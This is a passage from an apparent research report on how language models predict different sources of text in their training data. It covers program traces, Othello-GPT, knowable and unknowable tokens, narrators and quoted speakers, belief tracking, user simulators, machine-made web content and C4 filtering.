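Rahmani attributes the problem to tokenization. The separator "-." is a single token on its own, but the string "a-.-.b" splits into five tokens, none of which is "-.", so a model asked to split the string at the separator can't simply look for that token. Each function in the chain can also change how the whole string divides into tokens. Rewriting the programs to show intermediate values improved results by only 3 to 5 points, which suggests that hidden steps weren't the main problem. The experiment doesn't include a model that reads single characters, though, so the explanation is likely but not confirmed.

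A second experiment found the opposite kind of error, in which the model could do the calculation but failed to copy a line of text. The programs shuffled the values of five variables between 8 and 128 times, and the model had to track where each value went. Its accuracy fell sharply beyond 64 steps, usually because it miscopied the next command, which made every later state wrong. When Rahmani supplied the correct command at each step, the model got the final state right 90 percent of the time after 128 steps.

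The objection is probably strongest for longer programs. *CodeSense* (2025), which tests models on real code in Python, C and Java, cites earlier findings that accuracy falls as programs become more complex. A model that executes ten-line functions almost perfectly may still have to imitate what the output usually looks like when a program has thousands of lines.

### Language models as text games

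Text games also test whether a model has learned how an environment behaves. The player types an action, such as opening a box, and the game responds with a description of what happens, which follows from the game's rules.

In *ByteSized32* (2023), GPT-4 wrote the code for small games about everyday tasks. In one about burying treasure, the player had to put the soil back in the hole before putting in the treasure. Even after GPT-4 had a chance to correct its games, only 51 percent of three-action sequences matched how the physical world works.

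Wang, Todd and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?*, had GPT-4 predict a game's next state from its current state and an action, and judged it unreliable as a simulator. According to the survey *World Models* (2026), on a set of 76,369 state changes, GPT-4 was right on at most 59.9 percent of the non-trivial ones, and its cumulative accuracy fell below 1 percent after ten steps. That is about what one would expect if each step succeeded independently with probability 0.599 (0.599^10 ≈ 0.006).

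GPT-4 is several generations old, so the 59.9 percent figure is a poor guide to current models. Errors still compound this way in any model that reads its own output.

Later work mostly trains models on this task directly. Zhu describes several recent projects that fine-tune language models on records of interaction to predict the consequences of actions, often on websites. An agent can then test a click on the model before making it on the real site. One project uses reinforcement learning to make the predicted changes more accurate. Zhu warns that a model can predict plausible sequences without having accurately learned how the environment changes, and that standard training on text doesn't guarantee reliable predictions for unfamiliar actions or long interactions.

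### Othello games with no players

Most corpora mix the effects of rules with the choices of people, so it is hard to tell which of them a model has learned. Researchers separated the two with the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares, and a new disc flips any line of the opponent's discs that it encloses. A move is legal only if it flips at least one disc.

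*Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes Othello-GPT, a small transformer trained on lists of moves. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square a player can fill. The researchers gave it neither the rules nor a picture of the board. Othello has far too many possible sequences of moves to memorize, yet the trained model predicted legal moves with high accuracy.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) points out that in the main version of Othello-GPT's training data, a program picked each move at random from the legal ones. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, was trained to win, but Othello-GPT learned from games that nobody was trying to win, so it had no player's strategy to imitate.

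In this corpus, the earlier moves determine which moves are legal, and each move is chosen at random from those. Black has four legal opening moves, so the lowest possible loss on the first token is 2 bits. A model that guessed uniformly over the 60-move vocabulary would have a loss of log₂ 60, or about 5.9 bits. The rules of the game account for the 3.9-bit difference. White then has three legal replies, so the lowest possible loss on the second token is 1.58 bits, which a model can reach only by accounting for how the first move changed the board.

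Several groups have since looked for a representation of the board inside the network. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) credits Nanda and colleagues with evidence that the network represents the board in a simple linear form, and tests several other language models with new methods. Researchers disagree about whether such findings justify the term "world model". Whichever term is used, a model can have a low loss on this corpus without imitating an author's intentions, because the corpus contains none, and the model learns a set of rules from it.

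*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* also uses championship games. The rules are the same, but the moves were chosen by people trying to win, so the best predictor of these games needs both the rules and a model of how strong players choose. A single list of moves might not be enough to tell which corpus it came from.

### Knowable and unknowable tokens

Many environment tokens are nearly random. Software often labels records with long random identifiers, and a common format contains 122 random bits. One such identifier in a log adds 122 bits to the lowest possible loss on the page, about as much as 90 to 200 letters of English prose at Shannon's estimate of 0.6 to 1.3 bits per letter. When the same identifier appears again in the log, a model can copy it with almost no loss.

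Once a model assigns equal probability to every possible digit, random identifiers no longer push its parameters in a consistent direction during training. Each one still adds noise by pushing the parameters slightly toward the digits that happened to occur. *Token-Level Uncertainty-Aware Objective for Language Model Post-Training* (2025) reports that both reducible and irreducible uncertainty vary greatly from token to token. Irreducible uncertainty correlates more with the entropy of the model's prediction than with its loss, while reducible uncertainty correlates more with the loss.

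An ideal predictor could identify which of its uncertain predictions might improve with more training. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) tests whether real models contain this information. A model may be uncertain how to continue "Vänern is the largest lake in" because it hasn't learned the answer, but uncertain after "Vänern is" because many continuations are reasonable.

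Nobody knows the true probabilities for ordinary text, so Ahdritz and colleagues used a larger model's predictions as a stand-in. They took tokens for which a small model's next-token prediction was uncertain, and labelled each one knowable if the larger model's prediction was nearly certain and unknowable if it was uncertain too. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict the label from the small model's internal activations alone. The text came from Wikipedia articles written after the models' training data ended.

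The probe's score is the probability that it ranks a random knowable token above a random unknowable one, where 0.5 is guessing. With a small model of 7 billion parameters and a large one of 65 billion, the probe scored 0.93. The small model's own entropy scored only 0.54, because the test tokens had been chosen to have similar entropies. Without further training, the probe scored 0.79 on code and 0.88 on question-and-answer pages. Another family of models did worse on code, at 0.67. Tokens near the boundary between the two labels were also harder to classify, and including them lowered accuracy in one case from the high 80s to about 75 percent.

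A second experiment used artificial data that resembles a mixture of stored facts and coin tosses. Each question consisted of a first digit, 0 or 1, and a number identifying the question, and each answer was a single random digit. If the first digit was 0, the answer stayed the same throughout training. If it was 1, the researchers drew a new answer every time the question appeared. After training the model only to predict this data, they showed it a question preceded by a copy of the same question with an answer. For questions with fixed answers, the model raised its probability for the answer in the copy, even when that answer was wrong. For the others, it ignored the copy and kept its probability near one half.

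Ahdritz and colleagues turned this into a test that needs no larger model. They gave the model a prompt, one of its own guesses, and the same prompt again, and checked whether it repeated the guess. On the 7-billion-parameter model the test scored between 0.68 and 0.71, well below the probe. On the second family of models it did no better than the baseline. The test also depended on a marker separating the two copies of the prompt into different documents, and without it the score fell to 0.56.

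The larger model is an imperfect stand-in because it is sometimes unsure about facts that a still larger model would know. The labels also don't distinguish hidden state from randomness. If both models are unsure about the second Tallybook timing, 11.9, the method gives it the same label as a coin toss, even though the user only had to read it off the screen.

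## Quoted speech, dialogue and fictional characters: predicting several speakers

The Tallybook user copied timings from a screen and, in line 5 of the bug report, quoted a maintainer: "The new exporter should be no slower than the old one." The user chose neither the digits of the timings nor the wording of the quotation. But unlike with program output, somebody chose the words of the quotation, for reasons that may have nothing to do with the user's.

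### Author, narrator and speaker

A text that contains a quotation can have three layers. The author selects or invents what goes into it, the narrator is the voice that reports it, and a speaker is someone whose words the narrator repeats. In the bug report, the user is both author and narrator, and "In another thread a maintainer wrote" is narration. In a novel, the author may also invent the narrator, such as a butler who lies to the reader about where he was on the night of the murder.

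Because the author selects, a quotation is evidence about two people at once. If the quotation is accurate, the probability that the page quotes a particular sentence q is a product:

p(page quotes q | prefix) = p(speaker said q | prefix) × p(author quotes q | speaker said q, prefix)

Suppose the maintainer promised equal speed in 1 of the last 20 threads about the exporter and admitted in 4 of them that large files are slow. An annoyed user who has seen the promise quotes it 40 percent of the time, because it contradicts the timings, but one who has seen the admission quotes it only 2 percent of the time. The promise appears on the page with probability 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02 and the admission with probability 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.004. The promise is five times as likely to be quoted, although the maintainer makes the admission four times as often.

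For the best predictor, the log loss on the promise is 5.64 bits, of which 4.32 come from predicting what the maintainer says and 1.32 from predicting what the user chooses to quote. Training uses only the total, so a model that wrongly treated the promise as common (0.2) and quoting it as rare (0.1) would have the same loss. It could learn the correct probabilities from other pages, such as the maintainer's own posts. But if it mostly saw the maintainer quoted in complaints, the quotations it generated would make the maintainer seem more confident and more often wrong than they really are, as annoyed users' quotations do.

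In fiction, nobody said the sentence before the author wrote it. The first factor becomes the chance that such a person would say it, and the second the chance that the author would want it in the story. Authors don't necessarily work this way, but the product of the two is a convenient description of the result.

### A scene in which two people know different things

Here is an invented scene.

```
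1  Ines put the letter in the desk drawer and went out to lunch.
2  Piet took it from the drawer and burned it in the stove.
3  "You're back early," said Piet.
4  "I need the letter," said Ines. "It's in the drawer."
5  "Eat something first," said Piet.
6  Ines pulled the drawer open.
```

| Line | Whose words | Facts that the words may depend on |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | Narrator | Anything the author has invented |
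| 3 | Piet | Ines went out, and he has burned the letter |
| 4 | Ines | She left the letter in the drawer |
| 5 | Piet | He has burned the letter, and Ines thinks it is in the drawer |
| 6 | Narrator | Everything so far, including what Ines believes |

The words "said Piet" and "said Ines" belong to the narrator, so lines 3 to 5 each contain two voices.

Ines doesn't know about the fire, so line 2 can't affect where she thinks the letter is. But it does affect line 4, because an author who has just shown the reader a burning letter has a good reason to make someone ask for it. A good predictor should therefore raise the probability that Ines mentions the letter, while still expecting her to say that it is in the drawer.

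The characters' aims also differ from the author's. Piet wants to keep Ines away from the drawer, and the author probably wants her to open it. Suppose a hungry person would take Piet's advice and choose the meal 70 percent of the time. Suppose also that an author who imagined both continuations would keep the drawer version 90 percent of the time and the meal version 10 percent. The drawer then gets a weight of 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 and the meal 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07, so the probability that Ines opens the drawer is 0.27 / 0.34, or about 79 percent.

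If someone asked a language model to continue this scene to learn what a person like Ines would do, the answer would also reflect the author's taste for discoveries. For the same reason, a model can write a clever plan for a villain and then predict that the plan will fail. Villains' plans usually fail in stories, and the villain's wishes affect the loss only through what authors write.

### Who is speaking, and where the speech ends

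In the scene, the narrator names each speaker only after the speech has begun. A model reading from left to right has to predict "You're back early" before it reaches "said Piet", so its best prediction averages over the people who might be talking:

p(words | prefix) = Σ_s p(speaker is s | prefix) × p(words | s, prefix)

If Piet and Ines are equally likely to speak next, and Piet would say a given phrase with probability 1 in 1,000 and Ines with probability 1 in 100,000, then by the end of the phrase the probability that Piet is speaking has risen from 0.5 to 0.99. His name in the dialogue tag that follows is then easy to predict. Play scripts and chat logs name the speaker first, so a predictor doesn't have to infer the speaker from the words.

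The model also has to keep track of whether a quotation is still open. Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, gave early evidence that networks learn to do this from prediction alone. They trained recurrent networks to predict one character at a time, some on *War and Peace* and others on Linux source code. They found single memory cells with an obvious function. One switched on inside quotation marks, another counted down the length of a line, and others responded to comments in code.

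The quotation cell stayed on for about 230 characters in one example, even though training only traced errors back through 100 characters and so never directly rewarded a longer memory. Karpathy and colleagues suggest that the cell first developed on short quotations and then generalized to longer ones. They also compared their networks with a model that reads only the last 20 characters and so can't detect that a quotation opened 200 characters ago. On the novel, the 20-character model's loss per character was 1.195, compared with 1.077 for the best recurrent network. The cells they describe are selected examples, and a quotation cell indicates only that someone is speaking, not who.

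Punctuation alone is not enough to infer who is speaking. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) argues that language models can model the people behind a text, and tests inference about the speaker with an artificial encyclopedia. A third of the encyclopedia's authors believed one set of statements, a third believed a different set, and a third believed both, including the contradictions. Each article listed ten statements by one author and did not state the author's type.

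Andreas trained a small recurrent network on 10,000 such articles. A linear classifier could recover the author's type from the network's internal state at the fifth token with 98 percent accuracy. When Andreas started the network from the average state for articles of the first type, it wrote articles of that type 89 percent of the time. But each article had only one author, so the network never had to switch authors partway through, as a reader of the bug report must at line 5.

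### What each person knows

The usual test of whether someone can track another person's knowledge is a false-belief story, in which a character misses an event that the reader sees. The story of Ines and the burned letter would work as one. Psychologists call the ability to track what others know theory of mind, and many researchers now test language models for it.

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, looked for a character's beliefs inside the language model Mistral-7B-Instruct. In one of their stories, Noor, a barista, fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker replaces it with almond milk. In one version Noor sees the swap, and in the other she doesn't. The researchers added a sentence about what the pitcher contains, then trained linear probes on each of the model's attention heads, the components that carry information from one position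 in the text to another. They trained one set of probes to predict whether the sentence was true, and another to predict whether Noor would think it was true.

A probe could recover what was true from many heads. For Noor's view, probes on most heads did no better than guessing, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers were more than 80 percent accurate. Zhu and colleagues describe the view of someone who knows everything as the model's own belief. In this report's terms, it is closer to the narrator's view, since it consists of what the story has told the reader.

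Zhu and colleagues then tested whether these internal differences affect answers. When asked to choose which of two options a character such as Noor believes, the unmodified model was right on 95 percent of the stories in which the character sees the change and only 33 percent of those in which she doesn't. The second figure is below chance because the model tended to answer with the truth instead of the belief. They then shifted the activations of selected heads in the direction that the probes associated with "true for the character, false in fact". This raised accuracy on false beliefs to 66 percent and lowered accuracy on true beliefs to 85 percent. The share of stories for which the model got both versions right rose from 31 to 58 percent, while shifts in random directions did almost nothing.

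The same intervention was much less successful on DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat. Steering raised false-belief accuracy from 47 to 74 percent but lowered true-belief accuracy from 73 to 63, and the share of pairs with both right only rose from 37 to 38 percent. Without steering, GPT-4 got 97 percent of these pairs right, but only 40 percent when it had to infer a character's belief from what the character did.

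### How a model looks up a belief

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, worked out the steps a model takes to answer such questions. They mainly studied Llama-3-70B-Instruct, using templated stories in which two characters each fill a container. For example, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model must say what one of them believes a container holds, and the right answer is "unknown" if that character couldn't have seen it.

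According to Prakash and colleagues, the network gives each character, container and drink an internal label for its order of appearance, first or second. At the word for a drink, it stores the drink's label with the labels of the character and the container. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, the network brings their labels to the last position before the answer and uses them to find the matching drink label. It then uses that label to find the word for the drink. Prakash and colleagues call each of these retrievals a lookback.

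To test this, they ran the model on two stories and copied activations from the second run into the original one. In one experiment the correct answer was "coffee" for the original story and "tea" for the second. When they copied the activations at the final position from a layer after the 56th, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases, so by that point the network had already retrieved the word. When they copied from layers 34 to 52, it answered "beer", which was wrong for both stories. This makes sense if the copied activations contained only the label "first drink", which the network then looked up in the original story, where the first drink was beer.

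Another lookback handles what the characters can see. If the story adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions, the network creates a label at that sentence, in layers 10 to 23, and uses it to fetch information about Carla when answering a question about Bob. Because each story has only two characters, Prakash and colleagues couldn't establish exactly what information the network fetches.

They report similar results for two other models and a second set of stories. But the experiments covered only stories on which the model answered correctly, so they explain how the network succeeds but don't measure how often it does. The models had also been further trained as assistants. And these stories, like those of Zhu and colleagues, state outright who can see whom, whereas a reader has to infer from Ines being out at lunch that she doesn't know about the fire.

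Tracking characters' beliefs may be one case of a more general ability. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) gave models sentences in which a cup is blue in reality and green in a painting, then mentioned the cup again. At the later mention, a probe recovered the real color from a Qwen model with 96 percent accuracy and the painted color with 94 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing. The same pattern appeared for beliefs, dreams, films and reported speech, and also in Pythia, a family of base models. So a model can keep what a speaker claims separate from what the narrator has established. Doing so was harder with two objects that each had two colors, where retrieval was right 85 percent of the time for Qwen and 45 percent for Pythia.

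### The present speaker and the other speaker

In a dialogue, the speaker changes with every turn. A network could keep a separate record for each participant, or it could represent "the current speaker" and "the other speaker" and update who fills each role. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found evidence for the second arrangement in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic.

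Sofroniew and colleagues had a model write dialogues between a human and an AI assistant, and assigned each participant an emotion at random, such as an excited human and a melancholy assistant. For each of 171 emotions, they computed one direction in the network's activations for the human's emotion during the human's turns, another for the human's emotion during the assistant's turns, and the same two for the assistant's emotion. The speaker's directions were very similar whether the speaker was the human or the assistant, and so were the listener's. But the speaker's directions were nearly at right angles to the listener's, so the network represented the two separately. They got the same result when they renamed the participants "Person 1" and "Person 2".

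The model seems to switch speakers at the label that starts a turn. Sofroniew and colleagues measured the emotion directions at the colon after the word "Assistant", before the model had written its reply. These measurements had a correlation of 0.87 with those on the reply, compared with 0.59 for measurements at the end of the user's message. For example, the direction for calm could become more active after a frightened user's message.

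They also looked for a direction that would always represent a character's emotion, even when it had no bearing on what the character was saying. A classifier trained to find one reached accuracies between 39 and 83 percent on held-out dialogues, compared with about 7 percent for guessing. On ordinary documents, however, it responded weakly and mostly to passages with little emotional content, so they concluded that it had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues. They did find that when a text mentions a person again, the emotion associated with that person reappears in the later layers. This agrees with Prakash and colleagues' lookbacks. In both cases the network seems to store information about a character where it occurred in the text and retrieve it when the next words depend on it.

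A speaker's emotion matters for prediction because an angry customer writes differently from a contented one. The evidence that models represent speakers' emotions comes from one assistant model and from dialogues that a model wrote. Sofroniew and colleagues stress that these representations don't imply that the model feels anything.

### Conversations that people leave and rejoin

Kim, Sclar and colleagues thought that short stories make these tests too easy. When a story includes a sentence like "Carlos did not see this", the reader has little left to infer. For *FANToM* they instead used conversations that participants leave and rejoin.

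*FANToM* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2023) contains 256 conversations on everyday topics, written by a language model and checked by people. In one, Linda tells the others that her dog is a golden retriever while Kailey is away getting coffee. The model being tested then answers six types of question that all depend on who heard what. Some ask what breed Kailey would think the dog is, to be answered in free text or by choosing between two options. Others ask for a list of everyone who knows the breed, or whether each person in turn knows it. The strict "All" score counts a piece of information only if the model answers several types of question about it correctly.

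Kim and colleagues tested 13 models, including GPT-4, which on average scored more than 70 percent below human performance. Letting the models reason in writing first helped most of them, but not enough to close the gap. A model trained on part of the data scored higher than people on some question types but still did much worse than them on the combined score. Kim and colleagues consider a model's theory of mind illusory if it correctly answers what Kailey believes but can't list who knows the breed.

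Later results are better, but they measure different things.

| Source | System | Questions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026) | GPT-4o with a special reasoning method | Average over questions | 80.0% |
| *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* | People | Average over questions | 87.5% |
| *Mind the Perspective* (2026) | Best model with a different reasoning method | 324 belief questions | 97.5% |
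| *AURA* (2026) | Variants of an agent system | 400 questions of five types | 60–62% |

The 97.5 percent is 316 right answers to 324 questions, all about beliefs, whereas *AURA* also tested the lists and the yes-or-no questions. Differences in models and methods probably matter too. *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* notes that people also score noticeably lower on "All" than on the average, so part of the difficulty is getting every question right.

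One error that *Mind the Perspective* describes is treating a character who hears only the end of a conversation as if they had heard all of it. This is a failure to use the prefix, because the conversation shows when Kailey left and returned. Unlike the second Tallybook timing, the answer doesn't depend on hidden circumstances.

### Two players in a chess record

A chess record contains very little besides two people's choices. The players in this one are invented, and the moves follow an old trap.

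```
[White "Lind"]  [Black "Osei"]  [Result "0-1"]
1. e4 e5  2. Nf3 Nc6  3. Bc4 Nd4  4. Nxe5 Qg5
5. Nxf7 Qxg2  6. Rf1 Qxe4+  7. Be2 Nf3#  0-1
```

White and Black take turns, so it is always clear whose move comes next. Both players see the same board, but White misses a trap. On move 3 Black leaves a pawn undefended. White takes it with a knight, then on move 5 uses that knight to attack Black's queen and rook together, and Black delivers checkmate two moves later. A single policy, fitted by a single loss, has to predict White's fifth move by estimating what a player who misses the trap would do, and Black's moves by following a plan that relies on White missing it.

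Whoever filed the record wrote down the names, the moves and the result, without sharing either player's aim. Much of what they wrote follows from the rules. The numbers count the moves, the "#" marks the checkmate, and the final "0-1" means Black won.

The header includes the game's result, which neither player knew during the game. A win for White in the header makes White's better moves more probable, as in the earlier chess example, but the result in this header makes White's mistakes more probable. The predicted White therefore plays worse than Lind would, because Lind chose moves without knowing the result. Cloning White's play from such files would require hiding the result from the learner, much as de Haan and colleagues had to mask the dashboard light.

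The header helps lower the loss but makes it harder to copy a player. The same thing happens less visibly in novels, when a title or the first page gives away the ending.

### Chat logs

A chat log, like a chess record, has alternating turns and no overall author. The user starts the conversation and decides when to leave it, but doesn't choose the assistant's words. The service records both sides under labels. A base model trained on the log predicts both sides, but developers who fine-tune a model as an assistant usually compute the loss only on the assistant's replies.

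Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, did the reverse and trained models to predict the user's side of a conversation. They used about 344,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. For each one, GPT-4o wrote a short description of what the user wanted, without the details. The model learned to predict each of the user's messages from this description and the conversation so far, and to produce a special token where the user stopped replying. The test conversations came from users who were not in the training data.

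They compared these models with the more common method of telling an assistant model to play a user. They instructed the assistants to be brief, spread their requests over several messages and make occasional typos. The table gives some results for UserLM-8b, an 8-billion-parameter user model, and for GPT-4o.

| Measure | UserLM-8b | GPT-4o told to play a user | Real users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizing when the user ended the conversation (F1, 100 is perfect) | 63.5 | 1.4 | – |
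| Staying in the user's role when the assistant asks for the answer, % | 94.0 | 38.9 | – |
| Average rating as human-written by an AI-text detector, % | 80.2 | 3.3 | 90.2 |
| Different words in opening messages, % | 94.6 | 74.4 | 94.0 |

F1 combines the share of predicted endings that were correct with the share of actual endings that the model predicted. Other assistants told to play users scored between 3 and 15, so they also tended to keep talking. In the test for the second row, the user asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant said it was unsure and asked the user for the answer. GPT-4o, playing the user, answered its own question in 61 percent of the conversations, as an assistant would.

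Training a model to be one speaker evidently makes it worse at predicting the other. On the WildChat test conversations, UserLM-8b had a perplexity of 4.3 on the users' words when given a description of the user's aim, while the assistant version of the same Llama model had 21.4. The base model, without further training, did worse than either, at 48.1, but it was the better starting point for training a user simulator. On a second collection of conversations, the 8-billion-parameter model trained from the assistant version had a perplexity of 27.3, while the one trained from the base model had 14.9, or 7.4 when also given the description.

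Such a model imitates a population. Naous and colleagues trained it on users from many countries and leave simulators of particular groups to later work. A description of the user's aim narrows the range of messages, but the model still has to infer which of those users is typing, just as a reader of the scene has to guess who says "You're back early".

In a final experiment, Naous and colleagues had GPT-4o act as the assistant on 65 mathematics and programming tasks while different models played the user. The assistant solved 74.6 percent of the tasks when GPT-4o played the user and 57.4 percent when UserLM-8b did, and they take the lower figure as the more realistic estimate. UserLM-8b was also more likely than the other simulators to add requirements that weren't in the task, such as a name for the function, to repeat information that the task required, and to leave out details that it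 didn't require. Real users may well do these things too, but none attempted these tasks, so the experiment can't show whether UserLM-8b does them about as often as real users would.

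## Templates, editing and machine-made text

A chat log contains labels and times that neither speaker typed, because the service adds them when it stores the conversation. Most published pages also contain tokens that their authors didn't write. A site's software adds the menu, an editor writes the headline, and a moderator corrects a sentence. Publisher tokens are the tokens that publishing adds or changes.

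*Rho-1* (Lin, Gou and colleagues, 2024) reproduces part of a thread from a forum about the GMAT, a test for business-school applicants. The users are working out how many children a couple will have if they have one every J years, but the mathematics fills only part of the page. The forum software prints each user's number of posts, followers and "kudos" beside the posts. Two replies quote the same request for an algebraic solution, one user has a signature about fighting for your dreams, and a list of similar topics follows the last post.

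| Text | Process behind it | How hard it is to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Headers, menus, standard notices | A site template | Almost free after the first tokens |
| Timestamps, post counts | A clock or a database | Easy format, hard digits |
| Headline | An editor who has read the article | Hard, because the article comes later |
| Moderation note | A moderator filling in a form | Easy wording, harder reason |
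| Scanning error | A program reading letters from an image | Many bits for each error |
| Machine translation | A program with the original text | Hard content, because the original is missing |
| Text from another model | Repeated sampling | Usually easier than human text |

### Headers, headlines and corrections

Many blogs print a sentence that begins "You can follow any responses to this entry through". *What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023), which searched ten training corpora for such patterns, lists this phrase among the most common ten-token sequences in C4, a corpus made from web pages. If a model gives the start of this notice a probability of 1/500 at the end of a paragraph, its loss on the first token is about 9 bits. If it then gives each of the next nine tokens a probability of 0.999, its loss on those is 0.013 bits in total. The loss on the first token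 is high because the model can't predict whether the blogger has finished writing.

The words around a timestamp are equally easy to predict, but the digits are harder. A day has 1,440 minutes, so a uniform guess at the time of a post has a loss of 10.5 bits. The time in the edit note on the Tallybook page is slightly easier to predict, because the edit must come after the post. If it happened on the same day, only the 858 minutes after 09:41 remain, and the loss falls to 9.7 bits.

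An editor usually writes a newspaper headline after reading the article, but a model that reads the text in order has to predict the headline first. The joint probability of headline and article is the same in either order, so for an ideal predictor the order changes how the loss is divided between them but not the total. When the model predicts the article, it already has the headline, which the reporter may not have had. Similarly, when a chess record lists the result at the top, a model predicting the moves already has the result, which the players did not.

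Corrections can change how often authors appear to do something. Suppose users mention the version number in 10 percent of bug reports, and moderators add it to half of the others. The number then appears in 55 percent of published reports. The best predictor gives it that probability, while a good imitation of the users would include it only 10 percent of the time. If moderators always leave a note at the bottom when they add the number, the note has a probability of about 82 percent once the number has appeared, because moderators added that share of the numbers. Drafting is even harder to detect, since a finished text doesn't show the sentences that the writer deleted.

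### Scanned, translated and generated text

Some text reaches the web through programs that read letters from images of printed pages. Such a program might output "modem" where an inventor had typed "modern". If it does so once in 1,000 times, even an ideal predictor has a loss of about 10 bits when the error occurs. Averaged over every time "modern" was on the original page, the uncertainty adds only about 0.011 bits. A model can learn from these errors how often programs confuse the letters, but nothing about the invention.

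*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) reports that C4 contains many scanned documents. The website that supplied the most tokens was patents.google.com, though it supplies well under 1 percent of the corpus by Elazar and colleagues' count. Google translates patents into English by machine, and some older ones were scanned first. More than a tenth of the patents came from offices that require a language other than English. This is an upper limit on the share of translations, since many offices also accept translated versions.

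When a patent is machine-translated into English, the English page usually doesn't contain the original text. With the original in the prefix, a model could predict much of the translation. The inventor chose the content, but a translation program produced the English tokens, so a model trained on the page learns the program's habits along with the facts about the invention.

The problem is larger in languages with little text online. Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024), in *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, studied web content that exists in many languages. The translations were poor, which suggests that machines produced them, and they made up a large fraction of all web content in some of the languages with little text online. Low quality is only indirect evidence, but it seems unlikely that people translated low-quality English pages into so many languages by hand.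 Translated text also covers an unusual mix of subjects. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025) pairs English text with translations, and for the languages with the most data, the most common phrases concern hotels and legal notices.

Text sampled from a language model tends to be easy for other language models to predict. Binoculars, a program for detecting such text, relies on this. It measures how surprising the text is to one model and divides this by how surprising a second model's predictions are to the first.

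Machine-made text can also be very repetitive. *How much of an LLM-generated clinical corpus is actually new?* (2026) describes a corpus of 2.51 billion tokens, of which only 272.6 million are unique because the software that built it copied the same source text into many items.

### How much of the web comes from language models

The largest recent estimate comes from Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots from January 2019 to August 2026. They estimate that by August 2026 about 24 percent of pages contained text written or edited by a language model, and that this share has grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025.

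Detectors make mistakes, so the share of pages they flag isn't the share that models wrote. Visokay and colleagues treated every flag on a page from before 2022 as a false alarm. Their main detector flagged 4.5 percent of such pages in English and 28.5 percent of those that mixed English with another language. The false alarms clustered by site, which suggests templates triggered the detector. A commercial detector flagged only 2 of 20,100 pages from before 2022, which supports the assumption that the main detector's flags on such pages were mistakes.

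A simplified version of their correction is

true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

If a detector with a false-alarm rate of 4.5 percent and a detection rate of 72.5 percent flagged 25 percent of pages, the true share would be about 30 percent. The main detector achieved roughly these rates on English text it had not trained on. The actual analysis estimates the error rates together with the shares, separately for different kinds of page, and uses a second detector on pages with English.

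The share was 32.8 percent on pages only in English and 17.0 percent on pages without English. It was 29.5 percent on .com sites and 5.8 percent on .gov sites. The figure for pages without English is the least certain, because the detector found only 36 percent of the machine-made text in a test set from 2023-era models.

These are shares of pages, so a page that a model only polished may count the same as one it wrote entirely. Older machine translations probably count as human text, since many were already online before 2022. Visokay and colleagues also cite an audit of 186,000 American newspaper articles from summer 2025, which found signs of AI use in about 9 percent. They also cite work by the marketing firm Graphite, which found that the AI share of new English articles stayed roughly stable from early 2025 to early 2026. The share across the whole archive can still rise, because new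 pages keep being added to older ones.

### What the corpus builder changes

Developers don't train on raw web pages. They extract the text, remove duplicates and discard pages that fail quality checks, partly because, as Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023) put it in *Shattering the Agent-Environment Interface for Fine-Tuning Inclusive Language Models*, scraped text is only an approximation of what users want from a model. Each step changes the distribution that the model learns. If w(x) is the probability of a document on the web and k(x) is the probability that the filters keep it, the corpus distribution is

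P(x) = w(x) × k(x) / Σ w(x′) × k(x′)

where the sum covers all documents. If forum threads are 20 percent of the web, and the filters keep 10 percent of them but 40 percent of other pages, threads make up only 5.9 percent of the corpus, and of what a perfectly fitted model generates. This is why the document process includes the corpus builder.

C4 shows how much a few simple rules can do to clean up web text. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), which introduced the dataset, calls the result "reasonably clean and natural English text". Dodge and colleagues list the main filters, which delete lines that have fewer than three words or don't end with a closing punctuation mark. The filters also discard whole documents that have fewer than five sentences, contain placeholder text or a word on a blocklist, or aren't clearly in English. They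 reduced 1.4 trillion tokens from one Common Crawl snapshot to 156 billion, about 11 percent.

On the Tallybook page, these rules would delete the header, the command, the program's output, the table and the moderator's note, because none of those lines ends like a sentence. They would also delete "In another thread a maintainer wrote:", which ends with a colon. Two of the user's sentences would remain, along with the maintainer's sentence if a closing quotation mark counts as an ending. The filters would then discard the page for having too few sentences. If the user had written three more full sentences, the filters would have kept the page, but without the timings behind the user's complaint or the attribution for the maintainer's quotation.

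The blocklist removed about 30 million documents containing 42 billion tokens. The removed documents averaged about 1,400 tokens, compared with about 430 for those that remained, probably because a longer page has more chances to contain a listed word. When Dodge and colleagues grouped 100,000 of the removed documents by topic, only 31 percent fell into groups that were mostly sexual. Other groups concerned science, medicine or law.

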